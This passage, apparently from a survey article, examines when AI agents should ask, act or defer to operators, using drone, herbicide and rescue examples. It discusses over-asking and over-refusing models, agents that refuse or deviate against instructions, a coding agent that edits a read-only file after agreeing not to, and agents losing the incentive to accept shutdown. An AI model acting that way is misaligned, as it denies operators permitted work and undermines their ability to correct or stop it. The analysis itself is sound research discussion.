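The new plans scored 10% higher than the originals on average, and 8% lower than the best possible plans. Only 9 of the 144 sets of instructions failed to improve the score. Participants couldn't tell the planner to avoid fog, but they could tell it not to take photos in the foggy cells. An operator who cares about a bird reserve could similarly close the reserve's cells to the drone, even if the drone's model contains no birds, but they would first have to notice that the route crosses the reserve.

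Stating a condition sometimes worked better than dictating the steps. In the fog task, many participants planned to take a photo from a cell three moves away from the drone's next stop. Their instructions only ruled out the foggy cells, so the planner could choose a clear cell one move away. But in another task, with a hostile target, the planner followed the instructions in ways the participants had not intended, and their own plans scored higher. Singh and colleagues think the participants would have corrected these instructions if they had seen the resulting plans.

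The study is better evidence about knowledge gaps than about preference gaps, because the updates gave participants facts that the planner lacked, and part of the 10% gain reflects that information. The study also used hand translation, whereas an operator working alone would have to write the constraints or rely on software to do the translation.

### Reviewing a language model agent's plan

In Fouilhé and colleagues' study, the language model only translated questions and answers, while conventional software made the plans. Their results therefore don't show how well people can review a language model's plan.

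Comparing plans would be harder in some ways with a language model. A conventional planner applies the same criterion to the original problem and the restricted one, so the operator can trace the difference between the two plans to the constraint. A language model may write a different plan the second time for reasons unrelated to the constraint. Its plan may also leave out the step the operator would object to. In the AM-Bench tests, agents doing tasks like finding meeting times opened files containing credentials along the way. An operator couldn't catch that from a plan that lists only "Find three times for the meeting."

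Researchers could measure whether reviews work by adapting Sukkerd and colleagues' design. They would give people plans with and without an unwanted step and count how many of the unwanted steps people catch. Asking people whether they trust the agent is a poor substitute. Winikoff gave participants full explanations, contrastive explanations or none for the actions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Among the 104 people in the analysis, contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, but neither kind clearly led to more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

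Winikoff also suspects that one contrastive explanation did badly because it used the wrong alternative. It explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but participants may never have expected the robot to toss it. Winikoff therefore recommends letting users name the alternative themselves. This would help an operator who expected the direct route, but an operator who has never thought about the bird reserve still wouldn't know to ask about it.

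## What should the agent ask before it acts?

A question is worth asking only if some answer would change the plan. With the usual invented figures for the lake, the direct route takes 20 minutes, 6 of them over water, and the detour takes 26. The operator wants the direct route if their weight on water is below 1 and the detour if it is above 1. A drone that is sure the weight is below 1 doesn't need to ask, even if it has no idea whether the weight is 0 or 0.9. If the weight could be anything from 0 to 2, the drone has a reason to ask, but it only needs to know whether the operator would accept 6 extra minutes to stay off the water.

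Even then, the answer may not be worth the interruption. As before, if every weight from 0 to 2 is equally likely, knowing which route the operator wants lowers the average cost from 26 to 24.5, so the answer is worth 1.5 minutes. An operator who would rather lose 1.5 minutes than answer a message is better off if the drone picks a route without asking.

*Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning* (Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, 2021) builds this trade-off into the planner. Questions are actions with costs, and the planner looks for a branching plan that does well across all the types of user the agent might meet. The agent can also delay a question until the answer matters. In the paper's example, a tour guide suggests climbing a hill, sees that the tourist looks tired, and offers a café instead. Similarly, if both of the drone's routes start the same way, it can wait to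 ask until they diverge, when the operator may know more about the weather or how urgent the package is.

An agent can also ask fewer questions by asking only when its planner can't decide. In *Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018), the planner scores the ways of breaking down a task, turns the scores into probabilities, and consults an expert if the probabilities are too evenly spread. But this test can miss cases where the planner clearly favours an option the operator wouldn't choose. A drone with w = 2 clearly favours the detour by its own scoring, so it might never consult an operator who doesn't mind water at all.

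### Act, ask or propose a change

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give a rule for language model agents. The agent considers every preference that is consistent with what the user has told it, and works out which actions would be acceptable under each. "Acceptable" usually means best by the rule the user has stated. The agent then responds in one of three ways:

- It acts if at least one action is acceptable under every possible preference.
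- It asks if each possible preference has an acceptable action but no action is acceptable under all of them.
- It proposes a change to the constraints if no action can satisfy them.

If Γ(p) is the set of acceptable actions under preference p, the agent acts when the sets Γ(p) for all possible p share at least one action. The same test applies when the agent knows everyone's preferences but not how to combine them.

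In one example, four people are choosing an apartment to share and want to protect whoever likes the choice least. If their rankings were complete, they would take apartment 1, because nobody ranks it below third and every other apartment is somebody's last choice. The table shows what the agent should do when something is missing or the constraints are tight.

| Situation | Consequence | Right response |
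|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 may prefer apartment 1 to 3 or the reverse | Apartment 1 wins either way | Take apartment 1 |
| Resident 1 may prefer apartment 1 to 2 or the reverse | The one they prefer wins | Ask resident 1 |
| The group may want the best average rank or the most first choices | Apartment 4 wins either way | Take apartment 4 |
| As above, but they may also want to protect whoever likes it least | Apartment 4 or 1 wins | Ask which rule to use |
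| Rent up to 10,000, commute up to 18 minutes | Only apartment 3 qualifies | Take apartment 3 |
| Rent up to 7,000, commute up to 18 minutes | No apartment qualifies | Propose a rent limit of 10,000 or a commute limit of 52 minutes |

In the first two situations, no single resident has made the comparison, but the agent needs to ask only in the second. In the fourth, two of the three possible rules favour apartment 4, but the agent still has to ask because nobody has agreed to decide by counting rules.

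At the lake, suppose the operator insists that the drone arrive within 24 minutes and stay off the water. No route does both, so asking how much the operator dislikes water won't help. The drone should offer a choice between the detour, which needs 2 more minutes, and the corner route, which takes 24 minutes but spends 3 of them over water.

The rule is strict, since it makes the agent ask even when a compromise might do. A less strict approach uses regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best plan under the operator's true preference. If w could be anything from 0 to 2, the direct route and the detour could each be 6 minutes worse than the best route, while the corner route is never more than 4 minutes worse. A drone that minimises its largest possible regret would therefore fly the corner route without asking, even though no value of w would make its formula select that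 route. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses the same measure to let an agent stop asking once the largest possible regret has fallen to an acceptable level.

### Models that ask too much

Li and colleagues tested four models on 4,320 tasks that involved choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, sharing out objects and matching two groups of people. The tasks came in pairs like those in the table above. The right response was to act in one task of each pair and to ask in the other, so a model that always asked would get only half of the tasks right.

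| Model | Right decision | Both tasks in a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.5% | 70.4% |

GPT-6 Astra made the wrong decision in 303 of the 2,160 tasks where it should have acted, but in only 18 of the 2,160 where it should have asked or proposed a change. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 468 and 83. Both models were good at recognising when they needed to ask or propose a change, but worse at recognising when they should just act.

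This looks like the opposite of the AM-Bench result, where agents asked a question in only 4.9% of runs with missing constraints. The models and tasks differ, but a likely reason is that Li and colleagues' prompts made the gap obvious and offered asking as an option, whereas agents in AM-Bench could finish without noticing that a rule was missing. If so, better judgement about visible gaps would do little to reduce the constraint violations that Huang and colleagues estimate clarification would mostly leave unresolved.

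Choosing to ask or to propose a change is only useful if the agent follows through. Only 50.8% of GPT-6 Astra's responses had both the right decision and acceptable content. It correctly chose to propose a change in all 720 tasks that called for one, but none of these responses passed the full check because each lacked a resulting action in the required field. The original prompts hadn't fully explained what the checker required. When Li and colleagues explained this on half of the tasks, the share of fully correct responses rose to 94.4%, so the low score was mostly due to the prompts.

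Clearer instructions also improved the decisions. Decisions were best when the prompt also included a request for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. GPT-6 Astra then made the right decision 97.6% of the time, up from 92.6%, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 85.7% to 94.2%. Operators can therefore reduce needless questions simply by telling an agent to write down what it would do after each possible answer.

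Each of these tasks left only one thing uncertain, and the prompt contained everything needed to list the possibilities. But an agent doing real work has to come up with the possibilities itself, including preferences the operator never thought to mention.

### Stops the operator thought were unavoidable

In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli and colleagues generate some of these possibilities from the operator's likely beliefs. For example, a tourist asks an agent for a plan to get to an art museum. The tourist also wants to see the city centre, but doesn't mention it because they don't know about the metro and think every route goes through the centre. The agent knows that some roads are closed and sends them by metro, so they reach the museum but miss the centre.

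A place like this is a bottleneck, meaning a state that every route to the goal passes through. The centre is a bottleneck in the tourist's model but not in the agent's. Rewriting the agent's reward may not help, since for some tasks no single reward serves both models. The agent instead looks for stops that the operator may be taking for granted:

1. It starts with a set of models that the operator might have in mind.
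2. It finds the bottlenecks in each model. To test a state, it sets a penalty for entering it that is larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan still has a positive value, there is a way round, so the state isn't a bottleneck.
3. It combines the bottlenecks from all the models into one list of possible stops.
4. It uses its own model to check whether a single plan can make all these stops. If one can, it follows that plan without asking anything.
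5. Otherwise, it drops stops from the list one at a time to find the largest sets it can manage.
6. It asks about the stops it can't reach at all, then about reachable stops that conflict with one another. It finishes when it has a plan that makes every stop the operator might still want, or when the operator has confirmed stops that no plan can make.

The agent chooses its questions by solving a second Markov decision process, whose states record what it has learned and whose actions are questions. It can leave the unreachable stops out of this calculation and ask about them first. Tulli and colleagues prove that asking about them first never increases the expected number of questions.

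They tested the method on several kinds of grid world, comparing it with asking about every bottleneck. The table gives the average number of questions for two of those kinds.

| Task | Grid | Selected questions | Asking about every bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4 × 4 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Maze | 6 × 6 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Maze | 8 × 8 | 3.2 | 11.6 |
| Four rooms | 4 × 4 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Four rooms | 6 × 6 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
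| Four rooms | 8 × 8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The saving was large on the biggest maze but absent on the biggest four-room map. Each setting had only three runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The preparation also took more than five minutes on the 8 × 8 grids, which is a long time for a map with 64 cells.

The method reduces the number of questions partly by having the agent make stops that perhaps nobody wants. Suppose the operator wrongly believes that a delivery drone must pass a checkpoint on the far shore. If the drone can reach the checkpoint, it goes there without asking, even if this adds ten minutes and the operator has no interest in the checkpoint. The drone could have skipped the checkpoint if it had asked, but Tulli and colleagues penalize questions so heavily that a shorter route never justifies another one.

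### Can people answer correctly?

The method assumes that operators answer truthfully and can always recognise the stops they want. Tulli and colleagues consider this reasonable for simple cases, but their user study gives some reason to doubt it.

Fifty-four participants recruited online each received one of two scenarios. In the first, the participant wanted to visit a museum and pass by the port on the way, and believed the trip required a ferry. In the second, the participant wanted coffee from the dark roast beans on a shelf, and believed the robot couldn't reach the light roast in the fridge or pantry. Everyone saw two robots. One asked about every possible location or action (22 questions in the museum scenario and 5 in the coffee scenario), and the other asked a single question chosen by the method.

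Of the 54 participants, 68.5% said they would buy the robot that asked one question rather than the one that asked 22. The preference was statistically significant for the museum but not for the coffee. Perhaps the more interesting result is that nearly a third did not prefer the robot with fewer questions, since most people could be expected to.

Participants' answers matched the best way of doing the task only 68.1% of the time. Nearly everyone got the questions about loading coffee beans wrong, and 85.7% were wrong about whether to visit one of the stations. Tulli and colleagues take these errors as evidence that people's assumptions differ from what the robot should do, which supports the need to ask. But they also undermine the assumption that the answers will be right. If people answered three independent questions with 68.1% accuracy, all three answers would be correct only 32% of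 the time.

Wrong answers are especially risky for an agent that asks very few questions, because it has no other answers to check them against. If the tourist wrongly says that they don't need to pass the port, the agent drops that requirement and never asks about it again. The error rate may be lower outside the study, since these participants were answering about wishes the researchers had given them. Still, an agent could reduce the risk by describing the consequence of its plan when it asks: "I plan to take the metro, so you won't see the port. Is that all right?"

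### Hazards that nobody mentioned

Operators also leave out things they never imagined the agent would encounter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an engineer, Alice, who designs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward doesn't account for lava. When the robot reaches lava, its sensors produce a meaningless reading, and it may drive straight in.

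Their method, inverse reward design, treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants rather than as a definition of it. The robot assumes that she was more likely to write a reward if it led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true value of the resulting behaviour there).

β is how good the robot takes Alice to be at designing rewards. The robot then works backwards to the probability of each possible true reward. Because the environment Alice had in mind contained no lava, a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. What she wrote therefore gives the robot no information about lava. It draws a sample of rewards that she might have meant and picks the path that does best under the worst of them, which takes it around the lava.

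In simulations, this robot avoided lava much better than one that took the written reward literally. It also did so in a harder version where it had no lava detector, only 50 noisy sensor readings. The method worked less well when the robot first classified each patch of ground as grass, dirt or target, because it then had to infer what Alice might have meant from those labels instead of the sensor readings.

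In the lake example, suppose an engineer tested the drone only on inland routes and never set a weight for water. The drone considers 0, 1 and 5 as possible weights (again invented). In the worst case, a weight of 5, the direct route totals 20 + 5 × 6 = 50, while the detour totals 26 at any weight, so the drone flies around the lake. It does this only because the engineer might prefer to avoid water, and it has no such preference of its own.

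### Asking permission for side effects

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that divides the things it could change into those it may change freely, those it must leave alone, and those nobody has mentioned. It can ask the user about the unmentioned ones, and it leaves them alone until the user gives permission.

In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path would dirty a carpet, and other paths require moving boxes or opening doors. The robot first plans as if it were allowed to change anything, and notes that this plan would dirty the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet off-limits, and repeats this with different combinations of off-limits objects until the plans involve no new changes. One box and one door never appear in these plans, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

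If the agent may ask only one question, about a limited number of items, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose a drone has three routes to a new address: 20 minutes over a lake, 22 minutes over a school, or 30 minutes around both. It can ask about either the lake or the school. If it asks about the lake, the worst case is that the operator forbids the lake but would have allowed the school. The drone then takes 30 minutes, when asking about the school would have led to 22, so the regret is 8 minutes. If it asks about the school, the worst case is that the operator allows only the lake. The drone then takes 30 minutes, when asking about the lake would have led to 20, so the regret is 10 minutes. It should therefore ask about the lake.

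This calculation leaves out how likely each answer is. If nearly every operator forbids flights over lakes, the drone would usually do better to ask about the school.

In 1,500 simulated navigation problems with ten carpets, the method always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, and did so much faster. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only a few. A program gave the answers, so the tests don't show whether people would find the questions easy.

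The robot in these tests always had at least one safe path. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, covers cases where every known plan has a side effect that the user hasn't approved. The agent then asks about as few side effects as it can to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

### A preference against every change

A planner can also avoid side effects without asking, by minimising them. In the basic version in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022), the planner reaches its goal, then checks every fact that the goal doesn't mention and adds a penalty of 1 for each one that has changed since the start. The plan with the lowest total penalty is therefore the one with the fewest side effects.

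A plan that makes fewer changes doesn't always do less harm. In one example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and animals can't cross the oil. An ordinary plan caused 17 changes and cut the animals off from all three of their goals. The plan with the fewest changes caused 13 but still blocked all three. When the planner instead minimised the number of goals it blocked, it blocked only one, because it used the truck's limited ability to clean up oil where it mattered. This required knowing what the animals might want, and planning took 38 seconds instead of half a second.

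*Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, 2023) extends the idea to what people believe. A household robot that rearranges the kitchen cupboards may do no physical damage, but people will no longer know where things are. The planner can therefore include a preference that everyone ends up with true beliefs. In one test, this lengthened the plan from 7 actions to 32, although the planner had limited search time and may have missed a shorter plan.

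A planner can't protect what its model leaves out, as with the drone and the bird reserve. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't distinguish broken vases from whole ones. Inverse reward design is somewhat less limited, because it can respond to unfamiliar sensor readings.

Language model agents seldom have an explicit list of what they might change, and recent work tends to describe failures rather than offer guarantees. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses the term "boundary violation" for an agent that does more than the user understood they had delegated. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts checking with the user too little or too much as a failure. In one of its accounts, a user tells a coding agent that a directory is read-only and asks it only to propose a patch. The agent agrees, then gives itself permission to edit the file. A clarifying question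 would not have helped, because the user had already stated the limit.

### When caution causes the surprise

Any of these remedies could cause the drone's original detour. A drone flies around the lake if it plans for the worst possible reward, needs permission to cross, or counts crossing as a side effect. The operator wonders why the flight is 6 minutes too long, although neither the operator nor the drone prefers to avoid flying over water.

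Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a plan that avoids everything unmentioned may surprise the user by being needlessly inefficient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as carefully as lava, since Alice never mentioned either. They expect follow-up questions to be the key to solving this problem.

The agent can decide whether to ask by comparing its cautious plan with the plan it would follow if it had permission. If the cautious plan is a detour that adds 20 seconds to a drone's flight, the drone can take it without asking. If the detour adds 6 minutes, a question may be worthwhile, and if it adds an hour, the drone should almost certainly ask.

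The agent can also learn from what the operator left out, if the operator had the chance to notice the omission. If the engineer tested the drone on a map with a lake, watched it cross and still set no penalty for flying over water, the drone has good evidence that crossing a similar lake is acceptable. It doesn't have that evidence if the engineer tested it only over land. An agent that ignores this difference will either ask about things the operator has already accepted or treat an oversight as permission.

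If the cautious drone takes the detour, it should give its actual reason. "Flying over the water is too dangerous" would be misleading, because the drone doesn't know whether it is. If the drone instead says "Nobody has told me whether I may fly over water", the operator can give permission once and get the direct route from then on.

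## Should the agent ever keep its own preference against the operator's?

Suppose the drone has explained that it avoids water, and the operator understands this but still wants it to fly straight across the lake. More explanation won't help, because neither side is missing a fact. The drone has four options:

- It can comply and fly straight across.
- It can object, then wait and do what the operator decides.
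- It can refuse and stay on the ground.
- It can deviate by flying around the lake, and report that it is doing so.

If the agent refuses, the operator can still send another drone or a van. If it deviates, the operator is committed to a plan they rejected, and the agent's report is useful only if it arrives while they can still call the drone back. Objecting takes a message and a short wait, and the operator still makes the decision.

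### The case for agents that say no

In *The AI Rebellion*, Aha and Coman (2017) argue that agents should be able to object to the goals and plans people give them, for reasons that include safety, ethics and better information. They call these rebel agents, but they count reluctance and protest as rebellion, as well as refusal. A rebel agent normally cooperates with its operator. One of their models is an engineer who refuses to continue with a project unless her supervisor delays the release, because a flaw could endanger users' lives. Aha and Coman think that people and machines in a team should resist actions that undermine safety or ethics, and that an objection can increase trust in whoever makes it.

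A common example is a guide dog that refuses to step into the road because a car is coming. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a model of this behaviour for machines. The agent has a standing goal, such as the handler's safety. It works out what the handler wants and how they plan to get it, then checks whether the plan conflicts with the standing goal or the handler's own goal. If it does, the agent can suggest another plan, ask a question or, if necessary, override the command. A guide robot might recognise that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing its handler can't manage, and suggest another route at the turn instead of refusing at the kerb.

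These examples are persuasive partly because the handler would agree with the dog if they could see the car. The operator at the lake already has all the information the drone has, so this reasoning can't justify the drone's behaviour.

### Herbicide drones with the final say

In *The Ideal Rebellion* (2018), Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues tested a case in which the agents really have different priorities from their operator. Simulated drones spray herbicide on invasive plants, and each spray kills every plant within one square of the drone. The operator wants to destroy all the invasive plants, but the drones also try to spare endangered plants.

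If there is an endangered plant near the target, the drone tells the operator why it objects and suggests other targets if it can. The operator then accepts or overrules the objection. If the operator overrules it, the drone can give way or refuse anyway. In the tests, the program made both of these decisions at random, with probabilities that the researchers varied from 0 to 1. (Confusingly, the paper uses "rebelliousness" for a drone's probability of giving way.)

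When the operator overruled every objection instead of none, the share of invasive plants destroyed rose by about 60 percentage points, and the share of endangered plants that survived fell by about as much. The drones' willingness to give way changed these shares by only about 20 points, because it mattered only after the operator overruled them.

The drones' persistence raised Boggs and colleagues' mission score when saving endangered plants counted double, lowered it when destroying invasive plants counted double, and made no difference when both counted equally. The experiment therefore can't show whose preference should be followed, because that choice is already built into the scoring. The drones in these tests objected whenever an endangered plant was at risk and never compared losing one endangered plant with removing five invasive ones, although Boggs and colleagues present their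 agents as weighing good effects against bad ones.

*Rebel Agents That Adapt to Goal Expectation Failures* (Mohammad, Cox and Molineaux, 2020) replaced the random choices with a rule. Once the agent has seen one of its achieved goals undone, it refuses any further goal that would undo another. Over 2,000 simulated scenarios, this agent achieved a larger share of its goals than one that never refused. In the paper's example, spraying the last invasive plant would kill two native plants. By refusing, the agent achieves three of its five goals instead of two.

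This count treats every plant as equally important. An operator who cares more than twice as much about removing an invasive plant as about saving a native one would want the agent to spray. Mohammad and colleagues also suggest that the agent could look for a different plan instead of refusing.

### Stopping or finding another way

*R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares refusing with replanning. Its agents plan by breaking a task into smaller tasks until they reach single actions. Before each action, they check whether they are breaking, or about to break, a built-in directive such as avoiding red zones.

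In one simulation, an operator sends five drones to different places on a grid with ten red zones, which may move during the flight. Some drones ignore the directive. Others stop and wait for a new command when their next move would break it, and others choose the permitted move that leaves them closest to their destination.

| Drone's response to a red zone | Destinations reached, out of 5 | Violations per run |
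|---|---|---|
| Ignores the directive | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Stops | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Finds another way | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

Replanning did best, but the design heavily penalised ignoring the directive. A drone lost 1 point for an ordinary move and 20 for any move into, within or out of a red zone. Entering and leaving a zone therefore meant losing 40 points, when each drone started with 38. The operator in this scenario also wanted the drones to avoid the zones, but didn't know where they would appear next. The drones that replanned were therefore making up for what the operator didn't know, not imposing a preference of their own.

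In a later experiment, the same researchers tested a rule that doesn't serve the operator. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes 1,000 simulated rescues in which the operator told a vehicle to save a particular victim before a deadline. Some vehicles obeyed a rule against entering hazard zones, and others ignored it.

| Cost of entering a hazard cell | Victim saved, rule ignored | Victim saved, rule obeyed |
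|---|---|---|
| Six times the usual travel time | 72.6% | 81.3% |
| No extra time | 100% | 81.1% |

When hazards slowed the vehicle down, the rule helped it reach the victim in time, but when they didn't, obeying the rule made it too late for nearly one victim in five. A drone that avoids water could similarly help or harm its operator, depending on whether flying over water is really dangerous.

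The experiment also included vehicles that could turn aside to rescue other people. When hazards caused no delay, a vehicle that obeyed the rule but turned aside whenever this looked worthwhile saved the assigned victim in only 50.7% of runs. If it first checked that it could still reach the assigned victim, it saved that victim in 81.1% of runs and rescued more people in total (1.54 per run instead of 1.36).

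It is sensible for an agent to check whether its original task is still possible before deviating from it, but the answer shouldn't always determine what the agent does. If the drone in Dannenhauer and colleagues' story could deviate only when its original task had become impossible, it would fly past the car crash, which few operators would want.

### The case for giving way

An agent that overrides instructions is harder to plan around. If the operator has told a customer to expect the package in 20 minutes, a drone that might take 26 causes problems even when its reasons are good. The preference may also be a mistake, such as when someone forgot to remove a bonus for following shorelines. And if the package is late, the customer will complain to the operator.

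Mirsky, who favours some disobedience, accepts that it makes responsibility harder to assign and can reduce trust even when the outcome is good. Someone could also use an agent's ability to override instructions to trick it into overriding its own safeguards. Mirsky therefore recommends starting with settings where the agent and the people share objectives, defining clearly when the agent may act alone, and leaving ultimate control with human designers.

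An agent can also keep refusing without ever getting the operator what they want. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model a person who proposes each step and an assistant who either carries it out or blocks it. The assistant scores a point for blocking a harmful step and loses one for blocking a harmless step. In what they call a safety trap, no safe step leads any closer to the goal, so the assistant can keep scoring points while the person makes no progress.

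Hornig and Mirsky show that if a safe path exists, the best strategies for both sides lead to the goal. But in their model, the assistant always knows which steps are harmful. A drone that wrongly believed every lake crossing was dangerous could keep refusing a safe delivery.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that too much deference to humans could lead to catastrophic errors. It describes deference as a system leaving certain decisions to humans, possibly even when the system believes it knows better.

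### When waiting for permission pays

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent does better by letting a person stop it. In the model, a robot can act at once, announce its plan and wait for permission, or switch itself off. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person will stop the plan only if it is bad for them.

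In a variation on the lake example, suppose the drone is built to serve the operator's preferences and assigns a 50% probability to each of two values for the operator's weight on water, 0 and 3 (again invented). Compared with the direct route, the detour is 6 minutes worse for the operator at a weight of 0, but the equivalent of 12 minutes better at a weight of 3. The table shows each choice's average benefit over flying direct, in minutes.

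| Drone's choice | Operator always right | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly direct without asking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the detour without asking | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Propose the detour and wait | 6 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

Waiting is best as long as the operator makes the wrong choice less than a third of the time. But if the drone is certain that the weight is 3, it expects a benefit of 12 minutes from the detour, and any chance of a wrong answer makes waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for this trade-off when the robot's belief about the value of its plan follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

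benefit of waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × P.

S is how fast, on average, the person's chance of approving the plan rises with its value to them, and P is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore worth more when the robot is unsure and the person's decisions closely follow their interests, and less when the robot is confident and the person often makes mistakes. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

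Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure to choose useful plans. In the model, the person is also the only source of information about what they want. If there were other sources, the robot might have reason to disable its off switch, consult them and then decide.

Waiting can also be the wrong choice when each side knows something the other doesn't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an agent has code for deleting files. The operator knows whether the computer runs an old or new operating system, and the agent knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

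| Operating system | Payoff from running old code | Payoff from running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the operator does best by approving the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. The best plan is for the agent to run old code without asking and ask only about new code, which raises the average to 1.75. This works because old code does little damage on the wrong system, while new code can crash the computer. The advantage would disappear if the agent could tell the operator which code it had, because the operator could then make every decision without any loss. Garber and colleagues assume that asking doesn't lower the payoff. If it did, the agent would have another reason to act alone.

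These models don't give much support to an agent that simply has different preferences from its operator, because their agent wants what the person wants. A drone that prefers dry routes for its own sake would learn nothing relevant from the operator's refusal and have no reason to wait. Designers can avoid this by having the drone treat its preference as a guess about what the operator wants.

Even then, the guess may rest on a faulty model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors in such an agent's reward function can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey therefore argues for systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. For the drone, this could mean a separate "return home" command that works whatever the planner calculates.

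### When the agent's model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives a series of orders from a person. It can obey each order, or use the orders to estimate the person's preferences and do what seems best by that estimate. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model of the person is right, the best robot that acts on its estimate does better on average than one that always obeys. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

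The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the operator sends the drone around one lake because of a bird reserve, but straight across another lake of the same size that has no birds. A drone that considers only flight time and water can't tell the two lakes apart, so it may treat one of the orders as a mistake and fly over the reserve. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm, since it made the robot more obedient than necessary but still let it improve on the person's orders.

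The form of the agent's model of its operator also matters. A drone that assumes its operator uses a weighted sum penalising both time and water would disobey even the first order to fly the corner route, because no such sum selects that route.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for such errors. The robot obeys its first few orders and checks how often its model can explain each one. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. A trial period of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did no harm after the trial when none were. However, because the robot checks each order separately, it would detect the problem with the corner route but not the one with the birds, where either order makes sense alone and only the combination is puzzling.

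"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This advice seems especially sound when the operator may have unstated preferences, since the agent's model is likely to lack them.

### Whose preference is it?

The right response also depends on where the agent's preference came from and who would bear the consequences of ignoring it. The drone might avoid water because its designers wanted to protect swimmers, because it picked up the habit in training, or because its settings happen to balance speed and comfort differently from how the operator would.

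If the designers are protecting swimmers, telling the operator in advance prevents a surprise but doesn't remove the conflict. The operator can accept a late package, but can't accept a risk of injury on behalf of strangers. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) similarly would let a user overrule a refusal that protects only the user, but not one that protects other people. If there is no time to ask, the drone should keep away from the swimmers and report the change afterwards.

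Slavkovik and colleagues would also let users overrule an agent that refuses on ethical or legal grounds, provided the users understand the violation and accept liability for it. This is harder to defend. In one of their examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails. If the user overruled it, accepting liability would do little for the people who lost money. Their stricter rule makes more sense where such a refusal protects other people.

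A preference acquired in training has less authority, because nobody chose it. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a language model that does simple arithmetic itself when its instructions require a calculator, perhaps to save time or computing. The answer may be right, but the operator may have wanted the calculator's record for an audit. The agent can usually resolve this kind of conflict by telling the operator what it prefers, so that the operator can confirm that the step is required or let the agent skip it. This works only if the agent describes its habits accurately, and Yamin and colleagues found that language models' stated trade-offs often failed to predict their decisions. If there is no time to ask, the agent should follow the instruction unless doing so would endanger someone. Developers who discover a useful habit, such as caution near swimmers, can make it a deliberate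 rule.

A difference of taste is the easiest case. If the direct route's only drawback is a lower score under the drone's formula, the drone should mention the alternative once and then do as the operator asks. If it can't ask, it should take the route the operator would probably choose, even if its formula scores that route somewhat lower.

Risk to the drone itself is less clear. An operator who owns the drone can decide to risk it over the lake, but one who has hired it would be risking someone else's property. Slavkovik and colleagues raise this question of ownership, and would let users overrule a machine's self-protection only in an emergency. A hire company could set the limit and show it to customers before they book.

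Designers should also decide in advance what the drone does when every option breaks a rule. Waiting for instructions may not be safe, because hovering drains the battery. When an R-HTN agent faces conflicts with several directives at once, it picks one arbitrarily to deal with. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but a drone that must land on either a beach or a road needs a better way to choose.
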